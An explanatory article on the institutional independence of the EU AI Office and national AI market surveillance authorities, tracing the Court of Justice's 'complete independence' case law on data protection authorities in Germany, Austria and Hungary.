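# Independence of the EU AI Office and National AI Market Surveillance Authorities

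## Who enforces the AI Act and what independence means

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for others that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and places separate duties on companies that build the large models behind products such as chatbots.

The EU and its member states share enforcement of the AI Act. Each of the 27 member states names its own authorities. The European Commission's *Article 70*, the official online text of that provision, requires them to act "independently, impartially and without bias". The AI Office, which alone supervises the most capable models, is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, and the Act does not impose a matching duty of independence on it. The Treaty on European Union does require the Commission as a whole to be independent,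 and forbids its members to take instructions from any government. This protects the AI Office from national governments, but not from the commissioners above it, who are politicians. EU law is much stricter about data protection authorities, the national bodies that enforce the law on personal data. Since 2010 the EU's Court of Justice has required them to have "complete independence", which means that nobody outside them may influence their decisions, directly or indirectly.

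### The institutions

The Commission proposes EU laws and checks that member states carry them out. Its commissioners, one from each member state, decide together as the College of Commissioners. A proposal becomes law once the European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of national ministers, agree on it. The Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, has final authority over how EU law is interpreted. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, followed this legislative process. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

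Both the AI Act and its amendment are regulations, a type of EU law that is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". Unlike a directive, which sets a result that each country must write into its own law, a regulation applies without that step. But the AI Act still leaves each state to name its authorities and set many of the penalties, and a state might fail to do so.

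The Commission can bring an infringement action against a member state for breaking EU law, starting with a letter of formal notice. Governments had two months to respond in the cases covered in The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it sends a formal opinion and can then take the state to the Court of Justice. The European Commission warns in *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* that it may use this procedure against states that fail to name an AI authority. The procedure applies only to member states, so anyone who objects to the Commission's own conduct has to ask the Court to annul a decision or to rule that the Commission unlawfully failed to take one.

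### Who supervises what

In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) describes the Act's "hybrid enforcement model", which is part central and part national. The division is based on the difference between models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and developers can build it into many products. An AI system is what a person uses, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications.

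The Commission has "exclusive powers" to enforce the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models and must entrust this work to the AI Office, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, so in law the two are the same body. The AI Office can request information, ask for access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall the model, and issue fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes talks with companies as the preferred first step, with the formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough.

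Market surveillance authorities in the member states enforce the rules for most AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks national implementation, notes that the concept comes from existing EU product law, where such authorities check that goods on sale comply with the rules. For AI, they can monitor systems remotely, see a company's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. Each state also needs a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the private or public bodies that test certain high-risk systems before sale. Under the Act, both types are national competent authorities.

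States have wide freedom in choosing their national authorities. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Finland spread the work over existing agencies, including its energy and medicines regulators. But for certain sensitive uses in areas such as border management, justice and democracy, a state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions.

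A third supervisor, the European Data Protection Supervisor, covers the EU's own institutions and agencies, including the border agency Frontex and the police agency Europol. The Supervisor already polices how those bodies handle personal data, and EU law makes the office completely independent. Its holder, Wiewiórowski (2026), recalled in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech to members of the European Parliament, that many early commentators took the choice as a hint to member states to pick their data protection authorities too. The states mostly saw it differently, chiefly, in Wiewiórowski's account, because of the scope of "the market" they would have to supervise. The result is a little odd, because the Commission answers to a completely independent supervisor when it uses an AI system itself, while its officials who supervise the companies that make the models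 answer to the commissioners.

Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office also supervises some AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own model and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT fits both descriptions because OpenAI makes its underlying model and the Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. However, the duties that follow from the designation apply to ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

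For software that sorts job applications, the supervisor depends on who makes the software and who uses it. If a start-up builds it on another company's model, the start-up answers to a national authority and the model's maker answers to the AI Office. If the model's maker sells the software itself, it answers to the AI Office for both the model and the software. An outside employer who uses the software answers to a national authority in either case, unless the employer is an EU institution, which answers to the European Data Protection Supervisor. Several bodies advise these supervisors but cannot decide cases, including a European AI Board with one representative per member state and a scientific panel of independent experts.

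Much of the national enforcement system exists in law but not yet in practice. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. As of 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had named both types of authority, twelve that had made partial progress and six that had named none.

### When the rules apply

The Act takes effect in stages, and the 2026 amendment moved the largest of them.

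| Date | What applies from then |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, for example on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of companies that make general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
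| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

Before the delay, the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and from August 2027 for products. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The postponement leaves the AI Office and the national authorities at very different stages. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). National authorities can already enforce the bans, but the high-risk rules, probably the bulk of their work, do not yet apply. For some time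 yet, assessments of their independence will have to rely more on how the authorities are designed than on what they have done.

### Independent of whom, and how to tell

"Independent" can mean free of the companies under supervision or free of the government, and an authority can easily have one kind of independence without the other. Hungary appointed its Minister for Enterprise Development as market surveillance authority. Such a minister may have no ties to any AI company but is part of the government and so cannot be independent of it. An agency that ministers cannot interfere with may still hire from the industry it supervises and lose its best people back to it. Some rules cover only independence from companies, such as the requirement that the testing bodies that check high-risk systems before sale be independent of the firms whose systems they assess.

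Independence from companies and independence from government are connected, since a company that cannot sway the regulator may still sway a minister who can. Campaigners tend to want both. CAIDP Europe's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* describes a letter to the Commission, led by the consumer organisation BEUC, that asked for impartial oversight to protect consumers and limit bias and discrimination. The dispute over the AI Office is mostly about independence from government, because the Office is part of the Commission, the body that might influence it.

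A statute can call an authority independent without making it so. Four concrete tests show how independent a given authority is.

1. Instructions. Can anyone outside the authority tell it how to decide a case, or whether to open or drop one? Freedom from such orders, with nothing else added, is functional independence. The officials decide cases themselves, but they may work in a ministry's building, on its payroll and without protected terms of office.

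2. Appointment and removal. Who chooses the head of the authority, for how long, and on what grounds can anyone dismiss that person? A head whom a minister can dismiss at will does not need instructions to know what the minister would like. The Court of Justice uses the term "prior compliance" for this: an authority adjusts its decisions in advance to please whoever has power over it.

3. Staff and budget. Who hires the staff and assigns their work, and who sets the budget? The amount of money matters less here than control over it, because a generous budget that a minister can cut after an unwelcome decision is still a lever. Some dependence is unavoidable. Wiewiórowski credited the European Parliament's help in the budget negotiations for new recruits to the team that handles AI, so even a completely independent supervisor needs someone else's vote to grow.

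4. Review of decisions. Who can overturn what the authority decides? Review by a court is compatible with even the strictest independence, since judges ask whether a decision was lawful and not whether it was convenient. A minister who can substitute a different decision is another matter. When the AI Office fines a company over an AI system, the Court of Justice can cancel the fine, reduce it or increase it.

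The basic case for independence is that it makes a government's promise to enforce a strict law credible. When a real case arises, the company may withdraw a product, a foreign government may threaten tariffs, or an election may be close. Companies can foresee these pressures, and they have less reason to comply if they expect the government to give way. They have less reason to expect that if the decision belongs to people who do not bear the political consequences, which is also a standard argument for independent central banks. Such pressures exist in Brussels. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the other commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. People who propose laws should weigh such harm, but it is a problem if the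 same people, with the same concerns in mind, decide whether a particular company has broken an existing law. The report is about making policy and is no evidence that these concerns affect enforcement, but under the AI Act one institution does both.

The basic argument against independence is that nobody votes for regulators, yet rules that look technical often leave political choices to whoever enforces them. Companies with the most advanced models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as harm to democratic processes or public security, and the enforcer has to decide how much remaining risk is tolerable and how much reducing it further is worth. Voters have some indirect control over the commissioners responsible for these decisions, since the Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign by a two-thirds vote. They would have much less control over the board of an independent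 agency. Political pressure can also favour stricter enforcement. Uuk also cites a POLITICO report that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, complained that the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act was too weak. An agency protected from political pressure would have been free to ignore this complaint as well as calls for leniency.

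## Commission v Germany (2010): data protection authorities free of government supervision

In Case C-518/07, Commission v Germany, Germany argued against independent regulators on democratic grounds and lost. The case was about data protection authorities, which had to act "with complete independence" under a 1995 EU directive on personal data. The directive did not define the phrase, but the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2010) held that it rules out government supervision as well as influence from companies. Data protection authorities have worked under that standard ever since.

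### How German governments supervised the authorities

Germany had different data protection checks for public bodies and private companies. Data protection commissioners, at federal level and in the sixteen states (Länder), checked how public bodies handled personal data. They answered to their parliaments, and the bodies they checked could not normally give them instructions. Each Land organised the checks on private companies in its own way, but the Court found that every Land's law put the authorities responsible under state supervision.

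In Hesse, the commissioner for public bodies was independent and bound only by the law, while a regional office of the Land administration in Darmstadt checked companies under the supervision of the Hessian interior ministry (Ronellenfitsch, 2010, *Rechtsgutachten zur Neugestaltung der Datenschutzkontrolle in Hessen*). In about half the Länder, a single commissioner did both jobs (Tinnefeld and Buchner, 2010, *Völlige Unabhängigkeit der Datenschutzkontrolle*). The same office could therefore be independent of the government when checking a ministry but under its supervision when checking a company. Tinnefeld and Buchner name Bremen as an exception, since its commissioner answered only to parliament in both roles, but the Court recognised no such exception.

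The European Data Protection Supervisor, who polices the EU's own institutions, joined the case on the Commission's side. In the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Streithilfeschriftsatz zur Unterstützung der Anträge der Klägerin* (2008), a written submission to the Court, the Supervisor's representatives described three kinds of supervision:

- Supervision of legality (*Rechtsaufsicht*): a higher authority checked whether a decision was lawful.
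- Supervision of substance (*Fachaufsicht*): the higher authority also checked how the data protection authority had handled the case.
- Staff supervision (*Dienstaufsicht*): the government controlled the authority's internal organisation, down to approving official trips and holidays.

Every authority that checked companies was under staff supervision, and also under supervision of legality, substance or both. Supervision of either legality or substance made the government's view binding. If an authority ordered a company to erase its customer data, the ministry above it could replace the order with a milder one. Supervision of legality gave the authority somewhat more protection on paper, because the ministry first had to find the order unlawful, but the ministry made that decision itself.

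### Two readings of "complete independence"

The Commission opened the infringement procedure in July 2005 and, after Germany had twice defended its system, went to the Court in November 2007.

Germany argued that the directive required authorities to be independent of the companies they supervised and protected from outside influence. It called this "functional independence", which was narrower than freedom from instructions because a ministry could still instruct the authority. Germany said a ministry was not an outside influence, since it belonged to the same administration as the authority and both had to pursue the directive's aims. It saw ministerial supervision as the administration's way of checking its own work. On this view, even a ministry could have acted as the data protection authority.

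The Commission and the European Data Protection Supervisor thought that an authority must be free of influence from anyone, including other parts of the state. The Supervisor called this "360-degree independence" and divided it into independence from the organisation under investigation, from the government as a political decision-maker, and from whoever appoints the authority. The Supervisor had an interest in the outcome, because EU law describes its own independence in the same words. In allowing it to intervene, the president of the Court had noted that the ruling could be fundamental to its position.

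The two sides also disagreed about what the directive's drafters had intended. The Commission's 1990 proposal referred only to an "independent" authority. According to the Supervisor, Germany and some other governments tried during the negotiations to limit this to independence from the supervised bodies, but they failed to persuade the others, and the final text used the stronger phrase "complete independence". Germany interpreted the compromise differently. The Court declined to settle the point because it considered the directive's wording, aims and structure clear enough.

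### The Court's reasoning

The Court started from the ordinary meaning of "complete independence". For a public body, independence normally means that it can act "completely freely", without instructions or pressure. Nothing in the directive limited this to independence from companies, and "complete" implied decisions free of any external influence, direct or indirect. This alone does not answer Germany's argument that a ministry is not external to the authority, which the rest of the Court's reasoning had to address.

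The Court next considered the authorities' purpose. The directive was meant to let personal data move freely between member states and to secure a high level of privacy. These aims can conflict, and the authorities have to strike a fair balance between them. Their independence is meant to protect the people and companies affected by their decisions, not to give officials a privilege. The authorities must therefore be objective and impartial, which requires them to be free of outside influence, including that of the state and the Länder. The Court found support in the rules for the European Data Protection Supervisor, who may "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody". Because both sets of rules rest on the same concept, the Court concluded that national authorities also had to be free of instructions.

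The Court was willing to assume that the Länder governments only wanted the authorities to obey the law. But it objected that a government might be unable to judge a case objectively, because it may have an interest in the outcome. The government may be involved in the data processing, through a public contract or a partnership with a company. It may want access to a company's databases to collect taxes or catch criminals, or it may want to favour a company that is important to the local economy.

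The Court credited this point to the European Data Protection Supervisor, whose submission was more concrete. Companies that find data protection burdensome might consider it when deciding where to invest, which gives a government a reason to prefer lax enforcement. An interior ministry responsible for security wants to know as much as possible about who attends a large public event. If the ministry also controls the staff and money of the authority that is supposed to check such data collection, it can put its own interest first. The Supervisor mentioned ticket sales for the 2006 football World Cup in Germany, where security concerns had also played a part. These examples are probably the best answer to Germany's claim that supervision was purely internal, because they show that a ministry can have a stake in the case even if it belongs to the same administration as the authority.

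The Court held that "the mere risk" of political influence was enough to hinder the authorities' independent work, without finding that any Land had abused its position. It gave two reasons. The first was prior compliance, an argument it took from the Commission. An authority learns from a ministry's past decisions what the ministry will accept. If the ministry has cancelled several orders against large employers, officials may stop issuing them, and the ministry gets the result it wants without giving an instruction. The second reason was that guardians of the right to privacy must be "above any suspicion of partiality". People who suspect that a ministry influenced a decision have less reason to trust the decision, even if their suspicion is wrong.

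### Is a risk enough?

Advocate General Ján Mazák sided with Germany. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who gives the judges a public, non-binding opinion before they decide a major case. Mazák wrote that the Commission could not merely assert that supervision hindered the authorities. It was "up to it to establish that oversight does have such effects", and he saw nothing to indicate this. *The Independence Illusion* (2010) quotes this passage and agrees with him. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, published the article a week after the judgment.

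Mazák returned to his reasoning in a later case against Austria. He recalled in Mazák (2012), *Opinion of Advocate General Mazák*, that it is difficult to list everything complete independence requires, so it is better to examine how specific features of an authority influence it. That sounds close to what the Court did, but Mazák wanted evidence that supervision affected the authorities, while the Court was satisfied that it could affect them.

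Mazák's position has some merit. The Commission was accusing a member state of breaking the law, and the German system had existed for almost 30 years. If ministries had regularly swayed decisions in favour of companies, one would expect the Commission to have found at least a few examples, but the judgment contains none. The Court still has the better argument on this point. Prior compliance is hard to document, because an order that an official decides not to issue leaves no record. If a ministry has never intervened, it may respect the authority, or the authority may have learned what the ministry wants, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. Requiring proof of an effect would therefore miss the most successful kind of pressure. The directive also required authorities to act with complete independence, which is hard to reconcile with a ministry's power to cancel their decisions, however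 rarely it uses that power.

The Court's standard, based on the risk of influence, has no obvious limit. A government also gains some influence when it appoints the head of an authority or pays for its offices, yet the Court accepted that governments may appoint the leadership. It did not explain why it tolerated the risk from appointment but not from supervision. The European Data Protection Supervisor had offered a plausible distinction, that an appointing body must leave the authority alone once it has made its choice, whereas a supervisor is present in every case. By 2012 Mazák accepted that a risk of influence was sufficient, but he did not think the Court had demanded independence "in all conceivable dimensions". In his reading, the Court had left each feature to be assessed case by case. Its later judgments against Austria and Hungary dealt with staff, offices and terms of office.

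The Court also said little about the differences between the three kinds of supervision. It condemned state scrutiny "whatever form it takes", although supervision of legality is the easiest to defend, since nobody has a right to unlawful decisions. The Supervisor's submission supplies a reason for including it. Data protection law uses many open terms, such as whether a company's use of data is proportionate, so whoever has the last word on what is lawful often decides the case. It is less clear whether the ruling should cover staff supervision, because approving a holiday does not change a decision. Tinnefeld and Buchner concluded that staff supervision was hardly compatible with the judgment if another state body exercised it, but the Court did not discuss it separately.

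### The democracy objection

Germany's most serious argument was that the Commission's reading violated the principle of democracy, which appears in the EU treaties as well as in the German constitution. A data protection authority has quite intrusive powers, such as demanding information, ordering a company to destroy data and banning a business from processing it. In a democracy, someone accountable to voters should answer for such acts. In Germany that person is the minister, who is accountable to voters through parliament. But ministers can hardly answer for decisions they cannot change. German constitutional lawyers therefore speak of a prohibition on "minister-free spaces" in the administration. On this view, supervision protects citizens, because without it officials hold public power with nobody above them.

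The Court agreed that the democratic principle is part of EU law, that it had to interpret the directive in light of that principle, and that a complete absence of parliamentary influence would be "inconceivable". But it saw no conflict between the principle and the authorities' independence, for the following reasons.

- Parliament or the government may appoint the authority's leadership.
- The legislature may define the authority's powers.
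- The legislature may require the authority to report to parliament.
- Courts review whether the authority has complied with the law.

The Court added that independent public bodies already existed across Europe, including in Germany, often for tasks that should be free of political influence. The Supervisor had named the German central bank and the Federal Cartel Office, which enforces competition law. Germany objected that these were not comparable to data protection authorities. The Supervisor conceded that this might be true but said they showed that German law tolerated exceptions. The Supervisor also pointed to public audits and to dismissal in exceptional cases, provided that the reasons are unrelated to the content of decisions and a court can review them.

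German lawyers disagreed about how much of an obstacle the constitution was. Tinnefeld and Buchner wrote that the Federal Constitutional Court allows bodies outside ministerial control if parliament elects them and keeps sufficient oversight, for example through a permanent committee. Ronellenfitsch argued that ministerial responsibility has exceptions and is not so fundamental that Germany could defy the Court of Justice over it. Ronellenfitsch had an interest in the outcome as Hesse's data protection commissioner, because the parliament had asked for advice on moving the supervision of companies into that office. Still, the proposal addressed the democratic problem. It would make the commissioner more accountable to parliament, though parliament could not review individual decisions.

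The Court adequately answered the claim that democracy requires a minister above every authority. It explained less well how voters could correct an authority that stays within the law but makes poor choices. The head is appointed before making any decisions, and the authority reports after making them. The power to define the authority's tasks is also limited, because the directive required every authority to have powers to investigate, intervene and go to court, and a national parliament could not take these away. Judges can check whether a decision is lawful but not whether the authority should have spent its limited staff on hospitals instead of advertisers. The European Data Protection Supervisor stressed that authorities have wide discretion over such priorities and that their choices can affect society as a whole. The Supervisor meant this as a reason to keep politicians out, but a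 German minister could have used the same passage to argue for government supervision.

SCL went further and accused the Court of creating the absence of parliamentary influence that it had called inconceivable. That is too strong, because a parliament that can choose the head of an authority and question that person every year has real influence, though less than a minister who can overturn a decision. The better criticism is that the Court permitted these links to parliament but did not require them, so a government could appoint the head itself, with no vote in parliament.

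The role of parliament in the case is also often misunderstood. Peers (2014), commenting on the Hungarian judgment, wrote that Germany had provided for "too much parliamentary accountability". But the data protection commissioners who answered to parliament were responsible for public bodies, and the Commission did not object to their position. It objected to supervision by governments and the administrative bodies under them. A parliamentary committee may question the head of a data protection authority about the past year, but an interior ministry may not cancel the authority's orders.

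### How far the standard reaches

Germany's remaining arguments were about the limits of EU power. It said that the EU had adopted the directive to improve the internal market and could not use it to reorganise a national administration. It also said that EU law should respect a well-established system that had served as a model for others. The Court answered that data will move freely only if every member state protects it to the same level, and that this requires independent authorities everywhere. It dealt with the German system's long record in two sentences. Ottow's *The Different Levels of Protection of National Supervisors’ Independence* calls the ruling a clear interference in member states' freedom to organise their own institutions, which EU law normally respects.

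Germany was slow to comply. In April 2011, more than a year after the judgment, the Commission sent it a new letter of formal notice, according to a statement that Dissent (2011) reposted in *European Commission requests Germany to ensure independence of data supervisory authority*. The EU has since written much of the Court's language into the General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018. Article 52, as reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 52 GDPR Independence*, requires members of an authority to remain free from external influence, "whether direct or indirect", and forbids them to take instructions from anybody.

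It was less clear whether other regulators should have the same protection. Balthasar (2013), in *‘Complete Independence’ of National Data Protection Supervisory Authorities*, observed that the Court's arguments are not specific to data protection and would apply equally well to any regulator, or at least any with a duty to protect fundamental rights. Balthasar, a critic of the 2010 judgment, saw this as a problem. The standard already seemed stricter than the one for judges, who review these authorities' decisions. Mazák acknowledged that an authority might be independent enough to count as a court but not to supervise data protection, and called this an unavoidable consequence of the Court's approach.

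Balthasar is right that a government can have a stake in the decisions of many regulators, and that officials in any field can learn to anticipate a ministry's wishes. But the directive required "complete independence", and the Court relied on the word "complete". Ottow noted that newer EU laws on telecommunications and energy also restricted political instructions, though less strictly, and left open whether the data protection standard would spread to those fields. The Court considered political control of regulators again in a 2021 judgment on German energy regulation.

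## Commission v Austria (2012) and Commission v Hungary (2014): staff, offices and terms

The Court of Justice decided two more cases about data protection authorities before it turned to energy regulators. Germany had lost in 2010 because its governments could overrule the authorities. Austria and Hungary both argued that their authorities were free of instructions and that the directive required nothing more. The Court therefore had to decide which other ties to a government an authority could have and still be completely independent.

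### Austria: an authority inside the Chancellery

The federal president appointed the six part-time members of Austria's Data Protection Commission (DSK) for five-year terms, on the government's proposal. Professional bodies, the Länder and the president of the supreme court nominated five of them, and the sixth had to be a lawyer from the federal administration. The law made all six independent and freed them from instructions "of any kind". But the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department, supplied the DSK's staff and equipment and was also one of the bodies the DSK supervised.

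The data protection association Arge Daten complained about the DSK's lack of independence in October 2003, according to EDRi's *EC refers Austria to ECJ for lack of independence of DPA* (2010). The Commission opened procedures against Austria and Germany on the same day in July 2005, but took Austria to the Court only in December 2010, nine months after winning the German case.

In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), Austria first argued that the DSK was independent enough to be a court. Only courts and tribunals may refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice (CJEU), and the CJEU had accepted questions from similar Austrian bodies, including an environment tribunal. The CJEU replied that "complete independence" has its own meaning, based on the directive's wording and aims. It said that freedom from instructions is essential but prevents only direct influence, and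 that the directive also rules out indirect influence. The Commission had named three ways the Chancellery could exert indirect influence, and the CJEU accepted all of them.

The managing member ran the DSK's daily business. The DSK's internal rules reserved this post for the member from the federal administration, and a Chancellery official had always held it. The official still had a superior in the civil service, whom Austrian law required to guide staff, correct their mistakes, check their working hours and promote them according to performance. The superior could not lawfully tell the managing member how to decide a data protection case, but could write the appraisal on which the next promotion depended. If someone complained that the Chancellery had misused personal data, the managing member would be handling a case against their own employer. The Court found it "conceivable" that the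 appraisal would lead to prior compliance, and held that this possibility was enough to breach the independence requirement.

Austria objected that the DSK had chosen this arrangement itself and could change its internal rules. The Court rejected this argument because the directive makes the state responsible for guaranteeing independence, and the authority's consent does not relieve the state of that duty. This seems right, since a dependent authority might well consent to such an arrangement.

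The ruling on the managing member also settled a question from the German case, whether a government may supervise an authority's staff if it stays out of their decisions. Germany joined the Austrian case to defend such supervision, arguing that checking whether officials do their duty does not affect the substance of their work, and that German constitutional case law accepts such checks even on judges. The Court rejected this in a single paragraph because it could not rule out that a superior would indirectly influence the DSK's decisions.

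The DSK's office had the same weakness on a larger scale, since all its staff were Chancellery officials under the Chancellery's supervision. Austria said that they only carried out the members' decisions. Advocate General Mazák, who had sided with Germany in the earlier case, agreed with the Commission on all three points in his opinion in *Commission v Austria* (2012) and called Austria's distinction between the DSK and its office "somewhat feeble". The Court reasoned that the members depended heavily on the staff, because they had other jobs and the DSK had a lot of work. People who select the documents and draft the decisions have some influence over the result, even if somebody else signs. The Court added that, in any case, an authority whose staff belong to a body it supervises cannot be above suspicion.

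The Chancellor also had the right to be informed "at all times" of every aspect of the DSK's work. Austria defended this right as a constitutional minimum that linked independent bodies to parliament, and pointed out that the justice ministry had a similar right over the ordinary courts. The Court objected that the Chancellor's right covered everything and was unconditional, but it did not explain how being informed would give the Chancellor influence. Mazák came closer to explaining this by noting that the DSK also supervised the Chancellor, who could therefore ask how an investigation into the Chancellery was going. Officials who know that the subject of a file may ask about it at any time will probably be more careful about what they put in it.

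A narrower right to information might have survived, because the Court objected to the breadth of this one. The Court had accepted in 2010 that parliament may require an authority to report on its activities, and an annual report gives a government little it can use in a pending case. The Court did not say whether a minister may ask about, for example, closed cases or the authority's workload.

Austria won on only one point, the budget. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), again on the Commission's side, had argued that the Chancellery's influence was greater because the DSK had no budget line of its own. The Court held that a state may place an authority's budget under a ministry, provided that the allocation of staff and equipment does not prevent the authority from acting with complete independence. This condition is hard to apply because the Court did not explain how to tell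 a harmless budget line from a harmful one, and a ministry can punish an authority with a hiring freeze about as effectively as it can reward a managing member with a promotion.

The scope of the ruling on staff is also unclear. Lynskey (2016), in *The Europeanisation of data protection law*, asked whether an authority may recruit civil servants. Their close ties to former colleagues in the ministries could compromise the authority's independence, but an authority that cannot match private salaries may have few other candidates, especially in a small country. The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland was then challenging the Irish authority, partly because its commissioner and all its employees were civil servants. The Austrian judgment gives this challenge limited support, because the Court objected to staff who answered to superiors in the Chancellery. Civil servants who answer only to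 the authority are not in that position, although the hope of returning to a ministry may influence how some of them behave.

### Was the Austrian judgment more moderate?

Alexander Balthasar had criticised the 2010 judgment, but in *‘Complete Independence’ of National Data Protection Supervisory Authorities* he called this one "far more moderate" and a major step towards a fair balance between the authorities' independence and the coherence of the state's organisation and budget.

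Parts of the judgment support this reading. In 2010 the Court interpreted the directive in line with the rules for the EDPS, who has a separate budget heading. In 2012 it held that member states need not copy those rules. Lynskey calls the budget ruling a departure from the Court's earlier findings. That is a little strong, since in 2010 the Court used the comparison to show that national authorities must be free of instructions and did not discuss budgets. Still, the 2012 ruling showed that the directive does not guarantee national authorities every protection that the EDPS has.

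The Court also did not decide whether members of an authority may have other jobs. Mazák had pointed out that the employers of the other five members might influence them too. He wrote that if the Court continued to follow the EDPS rules, it could conclude that members must not have any other job. The Court mentioned the members' other jobs only to show how much they relied on the staff.

In other respects the CJEU's Austrian judgment is at least as strict as the German one. The Court repeated its 2010 test, including the ban on indirect influence and the requirement that authorities be above suspicion. It also applied the idea of prior compliance to a weaker form of power, an ordinary staff appraisal rather than the German ministries' power to cancel orders. Balthasar is right that the Court limited what complete independence requires, at least for budgets. But the Court also extended the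 concept to everyday personnel matters, so "far more moderate" overstates the change.

Balthasar still objected that the standard was stricter than the one for judges. As Lynskey reports the argument, review by less independent courts would itself compromise the authorities, and "premium class" protection of a single right does not justify all this. The standards did differ, since Austria's justice ministry could demand information about the courts, while the Chancellor could no longer demand it from the DSK. However, one reason to protect an authority more is that it can start investigations itself and may quietly let one drop, whereas judges decide cases that other people bring. If a ministry has too much influence over judges, the obvious remedy is to protect the judges better, which would not require weakening the authorities.

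Data protection also has a special legal status. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, requires an independent authority to check compliance with data protection rules, and the EU treaties contain a similar requirement. The Court cited both in 2012, so the EU's legislators could not abolish the authorities' independence by amending an ordinary law. Lynskey observes that other Charter rights, such as the right to property, have no specialised independent body. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2024) treats complete independence as part of the Charter. But the Charter's text contains only the word "independent", and Lynskey thinks this may leave room for a less demanding interpretation in future.

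### Hungary: a six-year term that ended after three

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor on 29 September 2008 for a six-year term. Parliament chose the supervisor and could remove him or her early only on narrow grounds, such as a conflict of interest, a criminal conviction or more than 90 days of neglected duties. Removal required a two-thirds majority.

Hungary then adopted a new constitution, which took effect on 1 January 2012. It replaced the supervisor with a new authority, and a transitional provision ended Jóri's term two years and nine months early. On the prime minister's proposal, the president appointed Attila Péterfalvi to head the new authority for nine years. Parliament lost its role in choosing the head, but the Court did not object, since it had accepted in 2010 that governments may make such appointments.

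Three Hungarian organisations had warned the Commission's president about the plan in October 2011, in a letter on the website of TASZ (2011), a civil liberties group. The Commission sent a letter of formal notice on 17 January 2012, after Jóri had left office. It made three complaints, but only the one about Jóri's removal reached the Court. The Commission withdrew another, that Hungary had not consulted Jóri about the new law, after Hungary produced documents on the consultation. The third was that the new law offered too many ways to remove the new head and gave the president and prime minister a part in this. Hungary amended those rules with effect from the last day of the Commission's deadline.

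In the CJEU's *Commission v Hungary* (2014), Hungary argued that the directive protects an authority's work and does not give any particular person a right to lead it. The law protected both the old supervisor and the new authority from instructions, and the authority had taken over the supervisor's files without interruption. On this view, only the person in charge had changed, and data protection in Hungary had remained under independent supervision throughout.

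The Court responded that the threat of early removal could lead to "prior compliance", where the head of an authority acts as the government wishes without being asked. If a state could end a term early in breach of its own safeguards, the head would be under that threat throughout the term. For example, a head considering an order against the interior ministry in the third year would know that the government has a majority in parliament and can reorganise the authority in the fourth. That knowledge could influence the decision even if nobody from the ministry made contact. Peers adds that dismissal may also harm the supervisor's later career, because they might not find another public post and companies may hesitate to hire someone who is out of favour with the government.

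The Court held that this is true even if the term ends because of a reform. The European Data Protection Supervisor had explained why in its 2013 pleading. If a change in the law were a sufficient reason to end a term, any government with a large enough majority could remove a critical supervisor. The removal would also be a warning to later heads of the authority that the next reorganisation could be aimed at them.

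Hungary argued that if the fear of losing a post compromises independence, so does the hope of keeping it, and the directive would then also have to forbid second terms and later public appointments. The Court did not answer this argument. Jóri could have stood for re-election once, and the EDPS can also be reappointed. Hungary had a point, since a supervisor who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Early removal is probably still the greater danger, because reappointment comes up once, on a date known in advance, while a government that can end a term at any time can retaliate for a particular decision. A long, non-renewable term would reduce both risks, but the Court has not required one.

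### What Hungary could lawfully have done

In Commission v Hungary, the CJEU confirmed that states may choose and later change their institutional model, but they must let the current head serve the full term unless the law's own grounds for removal apply. Hungary could therefore replace its supervisor with a new authority. But the Court noted that the two had essentially the same tasks, so a "mere change in institutional model" did not justify removing Jóri without transitional measures.

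Hungary could have delayed the new authority until September 2014. It could also have made Jóri the authority's first head for the rest of his six-year term, as the EDPS suggested. Hungary replied that Jóri had criticised the new model and did not want the post. The EDPS answered that Jóri's remarks to the press were informal and did not amount to a resignation. Advising the government on new legislation was part of the supervisor's job, so Hungary could hardly use his criticism as a reason to remove him. The Court agreed that Jóri had never officially resigned.

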